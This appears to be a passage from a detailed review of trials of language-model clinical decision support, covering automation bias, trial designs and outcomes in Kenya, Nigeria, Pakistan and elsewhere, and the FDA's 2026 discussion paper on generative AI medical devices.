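*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the physicians had told GPT-4 too little, using chat logs from the same trial and from a related one on treatment decisions. Physicians who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who pasted parts of it, summarised it or typed short, search-style queries. The physicians chose their own approach and may have pasted in the whole case more often when it was hard, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Still, it suggests that most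 of the loss came from what they did with the answers. In interviews, some said they had already settled on a diagnosis and only wanted GPT-4 to check a detail.

### Trials in which the model helped

The related trial on treatment decisions had a better result. From November 2023 to April 2024, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomly assigned 92 practising physicians to answer five cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case.

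A trial in Pakistan found a much larger gain. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. LUMS, the Lahore university whose staff led the trial, reports that 58 physicians first took 20 hours of training in using AI, including recognising its mistakes. Those then given GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, against 43% for those given conventional online resources. The control group's 43% left much more room to improve than the 74% in the American trial, although the two scores may not be comparable. GPT-4o alone again did better overall than the physicians who used it. But the physicians beat it in 31% of cases, which the lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, attributes to warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed.

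The newest of these studies, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), used spoken consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. In a random selection of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. Its developer had not fine-tuned the models but had connected them to more than 1,000 clinical guidelines.

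The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was correct more often with the assistant, 57% compared with 47.8%, but this difference could be due to chance. Assisted consultations took 10.7% longer. The doctors in the unassisted consultations could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a real clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

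How much a model helps also depends on who uses it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. A hospital that tests a tool with its junior doctors cannot assume that its specialists will also benefit.

Even where assistance helps clinicians, a clinician working with a model may do worse than the model alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that the combination did not always outperform AI alone. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%.

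### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias can cancel out a model's benefit, and researchers measure it by planting errors in the model's recommendations. From June to August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

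*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored 84.9% on average with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with a set in which half the recommendations were wrong, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed set. Since only half of the flawed set was wrong, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points.

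The trial had no group without AI, so part of that loss comes from not having good advice. The trial cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline without AI.

A model can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without prompts from an image-reading AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it supports the earlier worry that nurses may stop checking unflagged messages carefully.

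Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Sánchez also cites a study in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI, but one faulty model can give the same bad advice to every doctor in a hospital.

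Comparing how doctors with and without AI diagnose cases the AI gets wrong avoids blaming the software for mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. Cusacovich and colleagues did this by generating suggestions in every consultation but displaying them only in the assisted ones. When the main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could not see it gave a matching diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for those who could. The 17-point difference suggests some over-reliance, but with so few cases it could be due to chance.

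None of these experiments gives the net effect of using a system, because that depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose right advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If half the advice is wrong, as in the flawed set in Pakistan, users lose 10 points on average. If 5% is wrong, they gain 8. A hospital can estimate the net effect by taking the error rate from its local validation and the effects of right and wrong advice from a user study.

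These results weaken the common argument that less evidence is needed because a clinician will check the output. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that human review is not always effective and consistent. The US exemption for decision support also relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation, but physicians who could do so still followed planted errors.

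### Written cases, simulated patients and actors

The type of simulated case determines which of these problems a study can detect.

| Type of case | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written case for a clinician | Whether advice changes the clinician's reasoning when everyone has the same facts | Finding the facts, since the writer has already selected them |
| Scenario for a member of the public | What untrained people tell a model and what they do with its answer | The pain, fear and uncertainty of a real illness |
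| Patient played by a language model | How a clinician or model asks questions, over many repeatable consultations | The ways in which real people forget, misunderstand and ignore things |
| Patient played by a trained actor | How a consultation goes with a person who can hesitate, worry or object | Real symptoms, and whether the patient later follows the advice |

Written cases can mislead in either direction. In the test described earlier, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) challenges this result, arguing that the test's format alters the model's behaviour, but it also rejects the simple claim that a natural conversation would restore the model's ability to triage.

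Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people in the British trial. Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. When choosing the level of care, they were always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, whereas real people varied. The simulated users' scores for naming conditions were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard. A developer could therefore use simulated patients to find obvious faults early, but not to estimate how well the public will do with the model.

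Actors playing patients come closer to a real consultation, and medical schools already use them in practical exams. Medical Economics reports that AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, has outperformed physicians in simulated exams. But an actor has learned the relevant facts and will usually give them when asked, so actors are better for testing how a clinician or chatbot conducts an interview than for testing what untrained patients would volunteer.

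### Whether better models, interfaces or training close the gap

All the trials of language models described above used GPT-4, GPT-4o or other models from the same period, and today's models are considerably more accurate. That should help users who accept good advice, but it will help less if they keep ignoring half of it, as the British participants did. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in conversation slightly more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models will do better with real users or only widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform with it. Repeating the trial with a current model would answer this.

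Better models also strengthen the case for leaving the person out. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. The formula at the start of this section shows why that can happen. But GPT-4's 92% came from cases in which clinicians had already collected and summarised the facts, and Goh and colleagues warn against reading it as support for diagnosis without a physician. A fair test of the model alone would have it gather the facts itself and count dangerous errors separately.

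Changes to the interface look promising. The Spanish assistant needed no typing and suggested questions while the doctor could still ask them, which addresses the problem of missing facts. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that the format of GPT-4's explanations affected how accurately physicians diagnosed radiology cases.

Patients may benefit most from a chatbot that asks questions before it answers. Doctors learn a great deal from a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. The paper proposes checking whether a chatbot asks the key questions first, corrects unsafe plans, allows for uncertainty when judging urgency and leaves a usable note for the clinician.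 It compares models with and without a short instruction to do these things, and a hospital could easily repeat this comparison with its own prompt.

Every physician in both trials had taken the course, so the Pakistani results don't show what effect the course had. Trained physicians did much better with GPT-4o in one trial, but much worse in the other when errors were planted in its output. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to compare trained and untrained physicians, each with and without the model. They would also need to plant errors, because a course that only taught physicians to trust the model more would raise their scores whenever the model was right.

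### Why a vignette trial is not evidence about patient outcomes

No patients took part in Goh and colleagues' trial, although the paper's subtitle includes "A Randomized Clinical Trial". Random assignment makes the two groups of physicians comparable, so the trial can show whether GPT-4 changed their scores on those six cases, but the scores don't measure patients' health. A physician who names the right disease on paper may have to wait three days for a scan, and a patient may refuse the treatment. Some patients would also recover despite a wrong first diagnosis, because a later test would correct it.

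The study conditions also differ from those in real care. Physicians in these studies had around ten minutes for each case, no interruptions and no liability for mistakes. British participants earned £2.25 and were not ill. This could push the results either way. A frightened patient might describe symptoms less clearly than a volunteer, or might take a correct warning more seriously. Automation bias may also differ in a clinic, where doctors know the patient and can examine them. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) found no sign in doctors' notes that they had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments.

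The number of cases also limits the conclusions. A trial with 500 physicians and six cases would estimate the effect on those six cases very precisely, but would show little about the thousands of other problems that patients bring. Adding a wider range of cases would help more than adding physicians.

A simulated study is most useful to a hospital when it gives a reason to stop or redesign before patients are involved. In the message example, staff could take a few hundred old messages and remove the model's flags from some of the urgent ones. Nurses would then sort the messages with and without the model's flags. If they missed more of the unflagged urgent messages with the model than without it, the hospital would have to fix the display or the working rules before a trial in live care. If they did well, the hospital would have good grounds for that trial.

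## Trials in live patient care

In a live-care trial, clinicians or patients act on the system's output during real treatment, so researchers can measure whether patients recover, return for more care or are hospitalized. To attribute a difference to the system, researchers also need to know what would have happened without it. Trial designs differ mainly in how well they show this and in how much they cost.

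### Supervised feasibility studies

The most cautious first step is a small study in which a clinician watches every use and can stop it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE this way at a primary care clinic in Boston from April to November 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 without medical fine-tuning. One hundred patients described their symptoms to it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses, and the patients' doctors received the transcript. A physician followed each chat by video call, with instructions to interrupt if, for instance, the conversation could lead to harm.

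No supervisor had to stop a chat. Supervisors clarified or corrected something three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six such cases. Eight weeks later, reviewers looked up the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed the correct diagnosis for 88 of them and ranked it first for 55.

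This design uses real patients instead of actors, but it requires a physician for every chat and, without a comparison group, cannot show whether anyone's care improved. Zero stops in 100 chats is also compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. The patients were a favourable group because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the researchers excluded mental health complaints. The diagnostic score may also be too high, because no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients, and the doctor who made it may have read AMIE's list first.

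### Trials with a comparison group

The simplest comparison is between the periods before and after a system is introduced. The hospital with the message system could record how long urgent messages waited in the three months before nurses began seeing the flags and in the three months after. This is cheap and avoids comparing two different hospitals. But anything else that changed waits in those months, such as an extra nurse or the end of the flu season, would distort the result.

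Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, added rule-based reminders to its electronic records in 2019 and 2020 while also working to improve quality in other ways. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that within a year, adherence to guidelines was above 90%, against a national baseline of 40%. Because Penda was making other improvements at the same time, these figures don't show how much the reminders contributed.

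Randomising individual patients removes the bias, because both groups receive care in the same months and differ only by chance. It also needs the fewest patients. The main drawback is contamination, since a doctor who learns something from the system's advice on one patient may apply it to a control patient. Randomising patients would also exaggerate the benefit of the message system. Nurses open flagged messages first, so if a trial hid the flags on half the urgent messages, those patients would wait longer than they would without the system.

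Patient randomisation works better for tools that patients use by themselves. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a patient-randomised trial of PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA takes a patient's history and writes a report for the specialist. In South Korea, Hwang (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, randomised 45 dialysis patients to a chatbot that had access to their clinical results, the same chatbot without personal data, or standard care.

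Randomising by clinician reduces contamination, because each clinician either always has the system or never has it. It also requires a larger trial, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional patient provides less information. The required sample size is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar those patients' results are.

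In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues planned their trial at Penda with about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an intracluster correlation (ρ) of about 0.0056. If they had randomised the 16 clinics instead, with nearly 600 patients each, the same ρ would have given a design effect of about 4.3. Randomising by clinic stops clinicians from passing what they learn to colleagues in the control group, but with so few clinics, the two groups can differ a lot by chance.

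In a stepped introduction, clinics start using the system one after another in random order. A health authority with ten clinics might add one each month. The random order prevents the keenest clinics from going first, and the clinics still waiting show what changes without the system. Managers may agree more readily because every clinic eventually gets the system. But most care with the system happens late in the study, so the analysis has to separate the system's effect from trends over time. The study also takes longer, and if the supplier replaces the model in month five, the later clinics will be testing a different system.

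*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared two care plans for each patient at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw the patient, wrote a plan, and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician then examined the same patient, decided on the actual treatment, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Because both plans were for the same patient, differences between patients could not affect the comparison. But the model's advice never influenced anyone's treatment, so the study could not measure effects on health.

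| Trial | Model and sample | Compared with | Endpoint | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | GPT-4o; 39,849 visits | Clinicians without the tool | Diagnostic errors, judged from notes | 16% fewer |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | GPT-4o; 9,347 patients analysed | Clinicians without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
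| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | A language model in use in early 2025; 660 visits, 450 for this endpoint | The same health worker's plan before the advice | Plans with any error, judged by the on-site physician | 0.9 points fewer (4.0 fewer to 2.2 more) |
| PreA trial, China | GPT-4.0 mini; 2,069 patients | No chatbot | Length of consultation | 28.7% shorter (22.7 to 34.8) |
| Hwang, South Korea | GPT-4o; 42 patients | Standard care | Unmet information needs about medication | Standardised difference −0.64 (−1.39 to 0.12) |

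### Effects on notes and decisions

Penda's system, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic record. Each time a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews the entry and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. The prompt contains local guidelines and a few worked examples, so strictly speaking this is few-shot use. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship.

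In the 2025 study, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, who were chosen at random in blocks, according to a conference abstract with the same title, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026). Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that provided it without encouragement might see a smaller effect.

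Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran that study, but Agweyu and colleagues found the same pattern in the later trial, which was led from a Kenyan research institute. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it (interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the result for the treatment plan was similar.

Better notes can make the improvement in care look larger than it is. For example, AI Consult raises a red alert when vital signs are missing, which prompts clinicians to write down things they may have checked anyway. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55) or new diagnoses of high blood pressure (0.85, interval 0.67 to 1.08). Spending on antibiotics did fall by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

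In Nigeria, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments, but the on-site physicians saw little improvement. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, while the number of useless tests rose. The revised plans added 27 tests for anaemia, and one was positive.

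The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and only 53% of them would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those were helpful by this measure, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random. Giving the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's improved its advice on tests, but the model still made more than one unhelpful recommendation per patient.

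### Effects on patients

Agweyu and colleagues counted treatment as a failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients without knowing whose clinicians had the tool. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%).

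The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 nevertheless favours the tool, probably because the analysis corrects for the uneven split of the two groups across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. Because the raw and adjusted results differ in direction, the trial is weak evidence of a benefit. By the adjusted estimate, the effect of the tool could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

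The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Most of the patients had fevers or infections, many of which clear up whatever the clinician does. Clinicians also left much good advice unused. An expert panel judged 92% of 1,000 red-alert outputs at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and partly followed 57.3%. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

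The Chinese trial measured patients' experience, and none of its primary endpoints was a health outcome. The chatbot, PreA, shortened the specialist's consultation by 1.3 minutes, although patients first spent 3.5 minutes using it. Patients who used PreA rated communication at 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 in the control group, but they knew which group they were in. Specialists rated PreA's reports far higher for coordinating care than the control reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex. Almost any written history might have done well in that comparison.

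*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google's trial of chatbots that help patients prepare for an appointment, compares two structured assistants with a minimally prompted chatbot among American patients recruited between November 2025 and May 2026. Every group used a language model, so the trial can show whether the structure helps, but not whether patients are better prepared than they would be without AI.

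### How well earlier evidence predicted the results

Expert ratings predicted later expert ratings fairly well. The first Kenyan study suggested that AI Consult improved notes, and the trial confirmed this. The ratings predicted patients' health less well. Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda, but the trial found no clear fall in treatment failures.

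Quicker checks gave overly favorable results. When Penda's staff audited 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult, they found no unsafe output. In the trial, the panel judged 42 of 1,000 red-alert outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, though red alerts concern the most worrying cases. In the first study, there were 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool when GPT-4.1 graded the notes, and 13% fewer when physicians did.

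In Nigeria, the health workers reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. Three academic physicians who reviewed the notes of 59 selected patients also preferred the revised plans. The share of plans in which they found errors was 15.8 percentage points lower after revision (interval about 7 to 24). For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a drop of only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. The two groups disagreed mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians had more training, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work. The study does not show which group was right, but a reviewer who reads only the notes cannot see what the health worker overlooked.

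In Boston, physicians rated diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and from doctors without knowing which were which. The ratings did not differ significantly on diagnosis or safety, but the physicians judged AMIE's plans less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE's success in simulated exams therefore predicted its performance in a real clinic well for diagnosis but less well for planning care.

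Hwang chose GPT-4o after 15 experts had rated four models' answers to patients' questions, but those ratings could not show how much the chatbot's access to patient data would matter. Users of the personalised version had fewer unmet needs than users of the general version (standardised difference −0.86, interval −1.63 to −0.08), although both ran on the same model.

Raman and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Tiller and colleagues as evidence that models do worse in deployment than on benchmarks. That paper is an audit of the accuracy, references and readability of chatbots' answers, so it provides no evidence about live care.

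### Why serious harms need very large trials

In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubled them.

Suppose 0.4% of patients die or go to hospital without a system, and researchers want to detect a rise to 0.5%, or one extra case per 1,000 patients. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each group is:

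n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.004 and p₂ = 0.005, n is about 70,000 per arm, or 140,000 patients in total. Randomising by clinician with a design effect of 1.5 raises the total to 210,000. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, and at that pace enrolling 210,000 would have taken about five years. Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

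Taking outcomes from routine records would be faster than telephoning every patient. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so in principle it could reach 210,000 visits in seven months. But its records could miss patients who went to another hospital or died at home.

### When a surrogate endpoint is acceptable

A surrogate endpoint stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), researchers can more easily attribute a change to the model if they measure something the model affects directly, while outcomes such as death matter more but have many other causes. After the Kenyan trial, the medical reference service Epocrates suggested that future trials may need composite endpoints or measures of the care process.

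A surrogate outcome is reasonable if other studies have shown that improving it helps similar patients and the system has no obvious way to improve it while causing harm elsewhere. Raman and colleagues accept validated surrogates where the true outcome would take too long or cost too much to measure. For the message system, the time until a nurse opens a message about chest pain is a good candidate, because delay is dangerous in a heart attack. The hospital would also have to count any added delay to urgent messages that the system failed to flag.

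Reviewers' opinions of notes do not yet meet this standard, given the results in Kenya and Nigeria. A follow-up study of the Nigerian patients with high blood pressure could measure their blood pressure, the surrogate that drug trials rely on, six months after they received the revised treatment. This would also show whether they took the tablets.

A composite endpoint combines several events, which reduces the number of patients a trial needs. But the mildest events are usually the most common and can dominate the result. In the Kenyan composite, a return visit for unresolved symptoms counts as much as a death, so readers also need the figures for each component.

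### What DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI ask authors to report

DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers early clinical studies of AI decision support, when the system first affects real care on a small scale. It recommends that researchers describe the intended use, the patients and users, any user training, and how the system fitted into users' work. They should also report how often users followed the advice, what errors and harms occurred, how usable the system was, and any changes to it during the study. Halfway through the Boston study, for example, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become slow, so the results combine two models.

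CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. Researchers should report:

- the version of the AI system, its intended use and its intended users
- the criteria for including patients and, separately, input data
- how they obtained the input data and handled poor or missing data
- what the system produced and how it contributed to decisions
- any analysis of the system's errors
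- whether others can get access to the system or its code

Both guidelines predate ChatGPT, so a team that tests a general language model should also report the details TRIPOD-LLM covers. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI and also reported the GPT-4o release, temperature and full prompt.

### Whether trials are too slow

The Nigerian study is a good argument for requiring a trial, because a clinic relying only on the opinions of the health workers and the outside reviewers would probably have adopted the model.

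The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the paper came out more than a year later. Developers can object that a model will be out of date before the results appear, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and warn against treating their result as a fixed estimate. But most of the delay came after the trial had ended. Enrolment took 12 weeks and follow-up another two, while the team submitted the paper in December 2025 and the journal accepted it in June 2026. Researchers could avoid much of this delay by releasing their results sooner.

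Some findings also still apply after the model is replaced. Whether clinicians act on good advice depends partly on the alerts, the clinicians' training and the time they have, and a newer model changes none of these. A more accurate model could still produce better results, so a trial of an old version is stronger evidence about the workflow than about a newer model's accuracy. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy. A health service with a similar system could keep a randomised comparison running and analyse each version separately, although each version would then have fewer patients.

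Another objection is that some patients have no access to a specialist, so a tool that is worse than a specialist could still be better than their current care. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in OECD countries, according to Agweyu and colleagues. This shortage is a good reason to compare the tool with the care patients get now, as in both Kenyan studies, where the comparison group was clinical officers working without the tool. It is a weaker reason to skip the comparison, because bad advice is most dangerous for patients who have nobody to correct it.

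The money could also go to something else, such as hiring more physicians. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which adding one physician to a Nigerian public clinic improved patients' outcomes. In the World Bank edition of their paper, they conclude that language-model support for frontline health workers is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries. A cheap tool like AI Consult would not need a large benefit to be worthwhile, but a health ministry would still need to know that it has some benefit.

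Waiting harms patients if the tool works, which is the strongest part of the objection. But few health services can equip and train every clinic at once. If some clinics have to wait anyway, randomising their order takes little extra effort and can show within months whether clinics with the tool are doing better than those still waiting.

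## The FDA's 2026 proposal for assessing generative AI devices

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper on how it might assess medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It changes no policy and does not specify what evidence companies should include in an application. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

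The FDA asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency wants the feedback to inform future guidance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later. Until then, the agency made policy case by case, and the first predetermined change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had authorized them. Reviewers could likewise start asking about parts of the new proposal well before the FDA issues guidance.

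The proposal may not cover every zero-shot use. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to create new content, such as text or images. A hospital can use an image-text model without training it to score a scan against written labels, but a model that only does this creates no such content.

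Suppose a company builds a symptom app on a general model and writes only the prompt. Patients describe how they feel, and the app advises them to go to an emergency department, see a doctor soon or stay at home.

### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it: giving information without directing anyone, directing the user to an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Four of the FDA's examples show how the axes interact.

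| Function | How independently it acts | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event | Informs without directing | Delay preventive treatment until a later check-up |
| Advising a patient with chest pain whether to seek emergency care | Directs the user | Leave a patient with a heart attack at home |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Cause side effects or an allergic reaction |
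| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Cause fatal bleeding |

The advice about chest pain can be riskier than the antibiotic prescription, even though the app only produces text. If the app wrongly tells a patient to stay at home, no clinician sees the conversation, and urgent care may be delayed by hours. The antibiotic is for strep throat, which a test has already confirmed and which has a standard treatment, so the software has less to get wrong. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA also places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on the grid, and advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low.

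Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. When software acts more independently, fewer people can catch its mistakes, so harm becomes more probable. But the grid leaves out how often the software is wrong. A symptom app that misjudges one emergency in ten has the same position on the grid as one that misjudges one in a thousand. An app's position can indicate how much evidence to ask for, but only the evidence can show its error rate.

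Several details can move a function up the grid. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether the same output is riskier for patients than for professionals, because patients are less able to judge it, and riskier for generalists than for specialists. The British chatbot trial and the mammogram experiment support both ideas.

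The agency would also look at whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The agency would count sending too many people to hospital as a failure, as well as sending too few. Otherwise, the symptom app could get a perfect safety score by sending everyone to an emergency department.

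The position on supervised action rests on weaker evidence. The trial in Pakistan with planted errors showed that a doctor's approval does not reliably stop a bad order. If a doctor approves a hundred orders a day with one click each, the software acts more independently than its label suggests.

Covington notes that the grid does not settle whether a function is a device at all, how the grid's regions relate to the existing classes I to III, or what evidence each region calls for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that companies and reviewers place similar products in the same way. It also fears that small differences in wording could lead to large differences in requirements, and that companies would then design around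 the boundary instead of the risk. That fear is realistic, since a single word such as "may" affected how participants in the British regulator's workshop judged a product's output.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects to treating every product for patients as riskier. It contrasts a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment with one that recommends changing medication immediately. The distinction is sound as long as the patient still goes to the appointment, where a doctor can catch a mistake.

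### Testing the device and not only the model

The FDA would test the device as patients or clinicians will encounter it, not "the foundation model standing alone". The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that benchmark results for the model alone are unlikely to be enough.

This part of the proposal has the best support from published results. A test of the model alone would not have shown the benefit of personal data in the South Korean dialysis trial or the effect of guardrails on TORTUS's notes.

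However, the company can only test the configuration it ships. The surgical chatbot in Singapore, for example, made its one persistent error because of a gap in a local protocol. If a company let each hospital load its own protocols, the FDA could not find such an error in a review based on the company's sample documents. The hospital would still have to test the device with its own documents.

### Ten benchmark elements

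The FDA uses "benchmarking" to mean non-clinical tests that a company can run in large numbers. These tests could include published benchmarks and tests the company writes for its own product. The agency suggests ten elements in four groups, as Innolitics lists them, and would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What the tests would cover | Example for the symptom app |
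|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device escalates, and whether it reassures or alarms too much | The patient first mentions jaw pain in the fifth message |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Hostile prompts, hidden instructions, emotional pressure, gradual drift and needless refusals | The patient begs for a new insulin dose |
| Safety | Calibration and uncertainty | False confidence, and deferring to a clinician when in doubt | Two guidelines disagree |
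| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | The patient is pregnant |
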